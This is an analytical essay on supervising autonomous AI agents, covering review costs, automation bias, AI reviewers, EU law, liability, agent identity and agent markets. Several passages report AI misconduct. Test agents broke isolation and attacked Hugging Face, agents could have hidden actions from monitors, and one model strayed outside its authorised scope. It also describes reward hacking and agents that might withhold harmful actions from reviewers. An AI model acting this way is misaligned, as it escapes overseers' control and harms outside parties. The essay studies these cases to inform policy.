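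In Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu gives a reason to prefer AI tools that advise people over autonomous agents that decide for them, even if the agents make no mistakes. When one company sells parts to another, both gain from a deal but want different prices. People usually compromise, partly to protect their reputations and partly because few have the nerve to refuse every reasonable offer, but a company could train an agent never to compromise.

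Suppose a deal is worth $100 in total to a buyer and a seller, and human negotiators would split it equally. If the buyer's agent credibly refuses to take less than $90, the seller does better to accept $10 than to get nothing. If the seller has a similar agent, there is no deal and both get nothing. A company that can't be sure of having the only stubborn agent therefore has a reason to support a rule that keeps people in charge of negotiations. The argument is weaker if companies prefer agents that are good at finding compromises, which developers could also train.

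### Whether competition forces companies to delegate

Gwern's first argument depends on what human oversight costs and who benefits from it. So does Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms with close human oversight will lose to firms without it. A company saves money by removing a human check if the check costs more than it saves the company.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to keep human reviewers only while they prevent enough harm to justify their pay. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each of an agent's actions, so her review costs $1 per action. Without her, one action in 10,000 would cause $50,000 of damage, so she prevents $5 of damage per action. A company that must pay for all the damage will keep her. If nine tenths of it falls on other people, such as those living beside a polluted river, she saves the company only $0.50 per action,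 and it will save money by letting her go. If the agent improves until only one action in 100,000 goes wrong, she prevents just $0.50 of damage per action, and even a company that pays for everything has reason to let her go.

Competition forces delegation most strongly where speed decides who wins. A trader who approves each order by hand can't compete with a program that trades in milliseconds. Competition has much less effect where the law requires a person. Autopilots have long been able to fly most of a route, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with fewer. Customers who insist on dealing with a person can protect some jobs in the same way. Habit also slows delegation. Anthropic's records suggested that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

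The pilot rule works partly because a country can inspect any aircraft that lands there, but it can't easily tell whether a person approved the price of an imported window frame. If a country required human approval for every purchase, its manufacturers might lose business to foreign firms that use agents. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, reject the claim that geopolitical competition prevents governments from regulating AI. In a column in the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that major powers' fear of falling behind their rivals makes restraint harder, and that voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough. These positions are compatible, because a country that would lose a lot by restraining itself alone may lose much less if its rivals accept the same limits.

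An agreement would need to include the countries and companies that can build the most capable systems, set a limit that outsiders can measure, and penalize violations. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes in detail a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The US government would first ask companies that are based or do business in the country, or use American chips, to stop any larger training runs. It would then introduce licensing within about a year and urge other countries to do the same. It could lift the pause if they refused.

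Inspectors can check a limit on computing more easily than a ban on agents, because training that exceeds it takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Turning a tool into an agent may take only new software and wider permissions, which its owner can add in private. However, a fixed cap would gradually lose effect as better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Aguirre argues that people may lose surprisingly little by stopping short of superintelligence, since they have barely begun to use the systems they already have. If he is right, countries would have less reason to cheat. But the companies racing to build more capable models evidently expect larger gains.

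### How many actions people can check

If companies use agents, people can supervise them by approving each action in advance, by handling only the cases that agents refer to them, or by auditing a sample of actions afterwards. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will deploy agents by the thousands, and warns that keeping a human in the loop isn't always advisable.

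Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each taking 60 consequential actions an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, so the company would need 2,000 reviewers to approve all 60,000. Twenty reviewers could check 600, or 1%, which would be enough if the agents referred only that share to people, but safety would then depend on the agents referring the right actions.

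The table assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 60 an hour, and that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

| Method | Reviewers | Actions checked per hour | Harmful actions found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2,000 | 60,000 | 60, before they happen |
| Handle referrals, if agents refer 90% of harmful actions | 20 | 600 | 54, before they happen |
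| Handle referrals, if agents refer 10% of harmful actions | 20 | 600 | 6, before they happen |
| Audit a random 1% | 20 | 600 | 0.6 on average, afterwards |

The reviewers receive 600 referrals an hour however well the agents choose them. If they find only six harmful actions, they can't tell whether the agents are behaving well or failing to refer the worst cases. An agent might not refer an action because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because a reviewer's refusal would get in the way of its goal. A random audit of unreferred actions would show how many harmful ones the agents fail to refer.

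A company could also take the choice away from the agent by having ordinary software hold every payment above a certain amount, every new contract and every deletion of records until a person approves it. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible. At that rate, the 1,000 agents would take 480 irreversible actions an hour, which 16 reviewers could check. Agents might still get around the rules by splitting large payments into small ones, and nobody can list in advance every action that will prove hard to undo.

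Random audits are better at catching harm that agents repeat than harm they do once. If auditors check a random 1% of actions, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one instance of an action an agent has repeated 100 times, and a 95% chance if it has repeated it 300 times. A single transfer of the company's savings has a 1% chance of being checked, and the audit would come after the money had gone. If 16 of the company's 20 reviewers approve irreversible actions, the other four could audit about 0.2% of the rest. An agent would then have to repeat a harmful action about 1,500 times before they had a 95% chance of finding it.

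Reviewers have very different amounts of leverage under these methods. If every purchase needs approval from one of 2,000 reviewers, buying stops when they walk out, whereas agents checked by 20 auditors can keep working without them, and the company may not notice the difference for weeks.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

Reviewers miss things, especially when a machine seems reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the help of an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though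 their instruments showed it was mistaken.

Experts also follow wrong suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%.

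If reviewers approve half the harmful actions they see, even 2,000 of them checking every action will let 30 harmful ones through an hour. They will also have little to keep them alert, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 30 an hour will see a harmful one about every 33 hours. If agents instead refer 90% of harmful actions to only 20 people, each person will see one about every 22 minutes. Good referrals therefore save reviewers time and help them stay attentive.

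Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge what they see. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres might explain the fall. Even so, a company whose buyers only handle exceptions should expect their buying skills to decline.

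### AI that reviews AI

Companies can have AI systems check agents' work far more cheaply than people can, but a second reviewer adds much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose agents attempt 60 harmful actions an hour and an AI reviewer misses one in ten, so 6 get through. Adding an equally good reviewer that makes independent mistakes would reduce this to 0.6 an hour. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the harmful actions that the first one misses, 4.8 an hour still get through.

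Current models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, because the questions had only a few possible answers. But the larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

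Using a reviewer from another developer may therefore help less than expected, and giving the reviewer different information could help more. An AI that checks a payment against the bank's records can find an error that an AI reading the agent's summary will miss. Reviewers must also resist agents that try to persuade or deceive them, and a copy of the same model may be swayed by the same arguments. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own that might lead it to cooperate with the agent, though it could still share the agent's mistaken beliefs.

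### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers suitable training and authority.

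Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits count as high-risk, along with AI in some products that other safety laws already cover. The benefits office's agent would have to comply, but the window company's purchasing agent probably wouldn't.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per decision. One well-trained official with a stop button might be responsible for thousands of decisions an hour, and regulators or courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. Experimental evidence also suggests that awareness and second opinions don't do enough. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events that the machine failed to report. Two-person crews missed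 these events as often as people working alone.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 16 November 2026), the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU should fully enforce the AI Act. Lower-risk uses may advance faster, they write, but high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The advice isn't binding, but if legislators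 followed it, the window company's agent might need closer oversight because of its autonomy, even though buying aluminium isn't a listed use.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency the principle in its title would protect. It imagines a housing clerk who has 40 minutes each morning to check a machine's ranking of 200 applicants, which gives a one-line reason for each. She may move any name, but she has only 12 seconds for each and can't see what the ranking left out. The applicants have no way to reach her. A law can give her the authority to overrule the machine, but she also needs time and information to use that authority, and the applicants need a way to appeal.

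### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was outside the scope of their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack lasted about three days, while a person spending two minutes on each message or file would need over 2,300 hours to read them all, more than a year of full-time work.

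The incident is strong evidence against relying on instructions alone to keep agents within their limits. *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that a panel of 40 experts convened by the United Nations had already found that science can't guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. So many agents joined the same attack that the incident is also a reason not to use more copies of a model to supervise it. But the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so the incident doesn't show how often a purchasing agent would exceed its authority.

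Supervisors can also miss what agents do if the records they rely on are incomplete. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Adding reviewers wouldn't help with actions that none of them can see. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

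### Companies that stopped

OpenAI's response is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

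The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, then repaired the flaws they found. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. By late November, OpenAI had released a later model, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

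These events show that a leading company can accept delays of days or weeks. They are weaker evidence of whether one would give up a capability for good, or stay paused while a rival overtook it. OpenAI acted after public incidents that had drawn attention from governments and customers, so it also had commercial reasons to stop. It also decided for itself when the danger had passed. A window company choosing between an agent and a human buyer faces much less scrutiny, so its incentives could still push it to delegate.

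### Pacing development since October

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of his call, and US President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as opponents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace of development.

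*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes proposals for government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the company's next model. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

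The effect of a delay depends on how fast a company is progressing. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 99 weeks. If it stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still make about 87 weeks' worth at the old pace that year. The planned delay affects only the first stage of training one model, so it should slow overall progress even less.

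The length of the waiting period matters for a similar reason. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, so they were probably a month or more apart. With a 14-day wait, each could still have helped with much of the work on the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have kept a model out of that work until its successor had finished training. A longer wait would give people more time to examine a model before it shapes others, but this helps only if the company uses the time to do so.

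METR's work also shows the limits of outside evaluations that depend on a company's invitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that its researchers could publish their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for a company trying to slow a race. But the redactions also mean that outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

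Amodei expects good practices to spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race on capabilities, and that even its own safety standards are inadequate. Both can cite Anthropic's record since September. The company postponed training until January, but it also released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

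Governments have so far agreed mainly on voluntary measures. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, and that companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau supports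 the declaration's aims but says it won't work without regulators to follow up.

The EU is considering stronger powers. Finland and Estonia have asked for a joint plan for serious AI incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers called for a global safety agreement on 1 December. Hungary has proposed a team of EU experts to assess models during development and slow or stop work they consider dangerous. Its technology minister argues in 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so the EU's experts would need access to foreign laboratories. The EU could make this access a condition of selling AI in Europe, which would work as long as the companies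 valued European customers more than the time they might lose to delays.

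## Liability, identification and rules for markets with AI agents

Supervision is meant to prevent harm, while liability applies after harm has occurred. If a court can make a company pay for the damage its agent does, the company has a reason to take care, and the people harmed can seek compensation without relying on its goodwill. Lawsuits are an explicit safeguard, so people could keep using them even after losing their leverage as workers. But a lawsuit needs a defendant who can pay and evidence connecting them to the harm, and autonomous agents make both harder to find.

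### What controls a human agent

The law has long governed people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and company directors. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks how much of that law would work for AI. A human agent has to tell her principal important facts, stay within her authority and act loyally. The window company's buyer can't take a commission from a smelter, help it bargain against her employer or use the company's secrets for herself. Her employer reinforces these duties with pay, monitoring and penalties. A bonus gives her a reason to bargain hard, and if she cheats, an audit might catch her and she could lose her job, savings and reputation.

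Pay and penalties do little to influence an AI agent, which by default doesn't want a bonus or fear prison. A designer who made it want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Switching it off is the closest equivalent to dismissal, but that may halt a factory that relies on it. Many failures also come from a lack of skill, which incentives can't fix. For example, an agent may order the wrong alloy because it has never seen such a specification.

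Reviewers can't keep up with an AI agent, but monitoring still partly works because the agent can log every step it takes, which no human buyer does. Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, so a log is better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it.

Loyalty remains a problem even if the agent has no interests of its own, because its developer does. An agent might pass a customer's confidential information to a marketing system, or favour a supplier that pays the developer. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. It is less clear how to apply the duty to disclose, since researchers can't yet reliably tell what an AI system "knows". Even perfect loyalty to the user wouldn't protect other people, since an agent loyal only to the window company might still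 buy from the smelter that poisons the river.

### Instructions with gaps

A principal can't prevent all this just by giving better instructions, because no instruction covers every case. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out circumstances that matter. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain that nearly all contracts are incomplete because people can't imagine everything that might happen, writing it all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the facts. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

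The goals that developers give AI systems have the same gaps. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person whose only stated task is to carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases, but the person walks around it. Law and custom have added an unwritten term to her contract, and she follows it because she knows that a court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, or she might feel ashamed.

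A list of extra rules wouldn't do the same for the robot. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held equipment for a dying patient, and wrong again if the patient considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community would expect. Language models have made that more plausible than it was in 2018, because they are trained on a great deal of text about everyday objects and courts. But the person also respected the unwritten terms because they had something to lose. If an agent doesn't, its reason must come from its training or from a principal who will have to pay for the damage.

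Principals can also make matters worse by rewarding what is easy to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. If the window company scores its agent only on price, it should expect late deliveries and dirtier suppliers. A weaker reward for low prices may work better.

### When harm is cheaper than prevention

Making the principal pay for damage encourages precaution only if the expected payment is large enough. Suppose a small firm runs an agent that will cause $10 million of damage unless the firm spends $600,000 on a precaution. The firm has $1 million, and there is a 50% chance that a court will hold it liable. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is half of $1 million, or $500,000. On average, the firm saves $100,000 by skipping the precaution, and its victims bear $9.5 million of the damage.

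More generally, a firm will take a precaution only if it costs less than q × min(H, A), where q is the chance that the firm is held liable, H is the harm and A is the firm's assets. The usual reforms each change a different part of this formula.

| Rule | What changes | Expected cost of leaving the precaution out | Is the $600,000 precaution worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | Nothing | $500,000 | No |
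| Strict liability | The chance of liability rises, say to 90% | $900,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for the full harm | The insurer's assets back the claim | A premium of about $5 million | Yes |
| Developer liability | A developer worth billions can pay in full | $5 million | Yes, if the developer can take it |

Strict liability makes a firm pay even if it wasn't careless, so victims no longer have to prove a mistake inside a system that nobody fully understands. But a firm can't pay more than it has. This firm could lose at most $1 million, so even if liability were certain, it would refuse a precaution costing $1.2 million. Victims must also still identify the firm responsible. If they can trace only half of such harms to it, its expected payment stays at $500,000.

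Compulsory insurance removes the limit set by the firm's assets. Without the precaution, an insurer would expect to pay half of $10 million, so it would charge about $5 million plus its costs. The firm couldn't afford that, so it would have to take the precaution or stop running the agent. Requiring less than full cover would also change this decision, as long as the required cover was more than $1.2 million.

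This works only if the insurer can check what the firm has done. If half of all firms take the precaution and the insurer can't tell which, it will expect an average claim of $2.5 million and charge everyone the same. A careful firm would then pay for the precaution and get no discount. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set prices, and there is little record for new kinds of agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting their own system for doing so, but the concern is reasonable.

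Developer liability works best when harm is best prevented by changing the model. One $600,000 repair might protect a thousand customers, none of whom could have made it. Developer liability works poorly when the customer controls the risk, for instance by deciding how much money the agent can spend, and customers may grow careless if the developer always pays for the harm. Developers have even less control over models that anyone can download and modify.

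### Sharing the blame

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This is better than basing liability on who controlled the agent when it acted. Under traditional agency law, a principal's liability often depends on their degree of control over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

Agency law also makes principals liable for harm caused by their negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule could cover developers as well as users. Kolt is less sure about holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. Though it sounds fair, a higher standard might lead wealthy developers to avoid building specialised agents, leaving those for medicine or finance to firms that can't afford to build them well.

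The hardest legal question is foreseeability, because courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't have expected. Hadfield and Koh point out that this limit becomes a serious obstacle when an agent's instruction is as general as "make $1 million". Blycha and colleagues answer that courts usually require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, rather than exactly how it would happen. They argue that after so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company that uses one should expect some unpredictable behaviour. This seems the better view, at least for familiar harms such as unauthorised payments, but it would be harder to apply to a kind of harm that no agent has caused before.

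Courts can already apply existing law to AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer. But *AI Identity* (2026), a report on standards for agents, finds no jurisdiction with a liability framework designed for agents. It notes that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate on a delegated task. Some writers would make AI systems themselves liable, which would require the systems to own assets.

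### Knowing whose agent it is

Someone harmed by an AI agent can't sue its principal if they can't find them. States have faced this problem with people and companies, and solved it by registering them. Hadfield and Koh trace the practice to China's Qin dynasty, which gave its subjects legal surnames. Today, a company has to register before it can use many courts, partly so that others can sue it.

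*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes similar arrangements for AI. Identity binding would link an agent, or one of its actions, to a person or company with a legal identity. Certification would give some assurance about the agent's properties and behaviour. An agent ID would combine this information. The window company's agent might carry an ID with the company's registration number, the model's version, the agent's spending limit and a certificate showing the agent had passed a test. A supplier could check the limit before accepting an order, and an insurer could check the certificate before setting a premium.

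Blycha and colleagues say that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had the authority to grant that permission. For example, a password can show that an agent had access to a company's bank account, but not that the company's directors had agreed to let it borrow $5 million.

Copied agents are harder to identify because a thousand copies may have the same model, owner and instructions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) observes that some attributes can identify an agent without being unique to it. Investigators wouldn't know which copy signed a contract if the whole group shared one ID, but giving every copy a new ID would let an owner escape a bad record by starting another copy. It is probably best to number each copy and attach its history to the owner as well, though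 an owner could still escape that history by setting up a new company.

Responsibility is harder to assign and trace when agents delegate to sub-agents. A human agent can usually appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and she remains responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's actions. An AI agent can create sub-agents in seconds and has no assets to pay for their mistakes, so responsibility has to pass back to a person or company. If each handover has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, investigators could follow a chain of five handovers about 77% of the time and a chain of ten about 60% of the time. *AI Identity* finds no technical standard that covers delegation from start to finish.

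Registration can also shift power toward the state. The Qin surnames made it easier to tax people and conscript them for armies and forced labour. A government that could look up the owner of every agent could find out whose agents had organised a protest or donated to the opposition. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that linking an identity to an agent doesn't mean publishing it. The registry could keep owners' names sealed until a court ordered their release, which would protect people as long as the courts remained independent.

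Another choice is how long to keep records of agents' behavior. Permanent records let others avoid agents that break contracts, but they may also concentrate nearly all business among a few agents with long histories and exclude newcomers. Hadfield and Koh therefore consider the value of long-lived records ambiguous.

### Keeping agent markets at a distance

Even good records may come too late when many agents make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Agents can also harm customers without any obvious error. In laboratory experiments and real markets, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

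One response is to let agents trade in linked digital markets that are partly separate from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls this a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. The paper argues that people need to set the limits in advance because they will often be too slow to intervene.

Suppose 500 purchasing agents trade metal contracts using credits, and the market's operator converts no more than $1 million of credits into dollars each day. If a shared error leads the agents to agree to $50 million of bad contracts in a minute, only $1 million can be converted into dollars on the first day, and people have time to cancel the rest. But a legitimate $5 million purchase would take five days, so firms would press the operator to raise the limit.

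A completely sealed market would be useless to a company that needs real aluminium. A limit on payments contains only some of the damage, because information can get out even when money can't. If the price of aluminium collapses inside the market, a smelter outside might see it and lay off workers before anyone discovers that the agents were wrong.

Regulators could combine these limits with licensing. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might need special training to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, much as people need a licence, and might have to use approved platforms that allow monitoring. The operator of such a platform would gain a lot of power, since it would decide which agents could trade and on what terms.

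### An economy of six agents

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much that kind of power can matter. It used 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay in the simulation and used a little more each time it called the model. Agents could earn more energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. For up to 25 days, they could send messages, vote and give each other energy. Nobody told them to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

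In the main comparison, which used 12 of the worlds, the agents elected a leader. In half of these worlds the leader assigned the puzzles, while in the other half the leader had only a title and a computer assigned them at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to puzzles and one for energy. This average was 0.085 higher where leaders assigned the puzzles. Most of the increase was in energy, and these leaders also gave themselves more of the puzzles. But work was better organised in their worlds, with about 2.7 fewer days on which puzzles went unassigned, and the longest any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

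The agents made 86 gifts or loans of energy in the 12 main worlds, and 30 of these kept a recipient going past the next daily charge. Some agents traded votes for work. One promised a supporter a share of the puzzles, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made survival independent of energy. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but the agents kept competing for control of the puzzles. Replacing political words with neutral symbols didn't stop that competition either.

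A regulator would therefore learn more from who can assign work and move money than from agents' titles or messages. When Zhang and Shang searched for promises using only the text of the messages, the results mixed real commitments with requests and hypothetical remarks, so they checked the messages against records of what the agents then did.

The experiment is too small to support a general law of agent economies. The main comparison had only three worlds for each combination of model family and rule, and its p-value of 0.025 exactly met the threshold the researchers had registered. The worlds offered only one kind of paid work. The models had also learned from human writing, which contains many examples of elections and broken promises, so they may have been repeating familiar patterns rather than inventing institutions. The worlds contained no people, so the results don't show how such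 an economy would affect them.

### Unequal agents

Rules that apply equally to all agents can still leave some owners with more power than others. The gaps in power that Sharp and colleagues expect could persist even if everyone could buy the same agents at the same price.

Suppose a family's roof needs repair and their insurer could reasonably pay anything from $10,000 to $30,000. If the two sides' AI agents are equally skilled, they might settle on $20,000. If the insurer's agent is better, the insurer might pay only $15,000. A better agent would recover that $5,000 for the family, but if it costs $6,000, it makes sense for them not to buy it. It does make sense for the insurer to buy a better agent, because it can use the agent on 100,000 similar claims and save $500 million. As a result, the insurer wins nearly every dispute.

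Families could narrow the gap by sharing an agent through a union or a consumer association. Liability rules may widen it by requiring a licence and insurance. If these cost $50,000 a year, the insurer would barely be affected, but most families and many small firms could not afford to run their own agent. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by basing the requirements on how much harm an agent can do.

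Developers may end up on both sides of a dispute. Kolt imagines two customers whose agents bargain with each other even though one company built and runs both. Hadfield and Koh add that a developer could sell competing shops agents that are especially good at keeping prices high, so the shops wouldn't need to agree to fix prices. A duty of loyalty to each customer wouldn't help here because the shops would benefit from the high prices, so competition authorities would have to protect shoppers.

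### What a court can compel

California is testing how far existing law reaches. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary protections. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its controls and published detailed reports.

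The complaint alleges harm beyond Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A California court could order the company to change how it tests models, which would also protect Australians, but Australia would probably need its own case to recover its losses. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

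Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The other remedies Bonta has requested could matter much more. They are an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to calculate what a company earned from a careless test.

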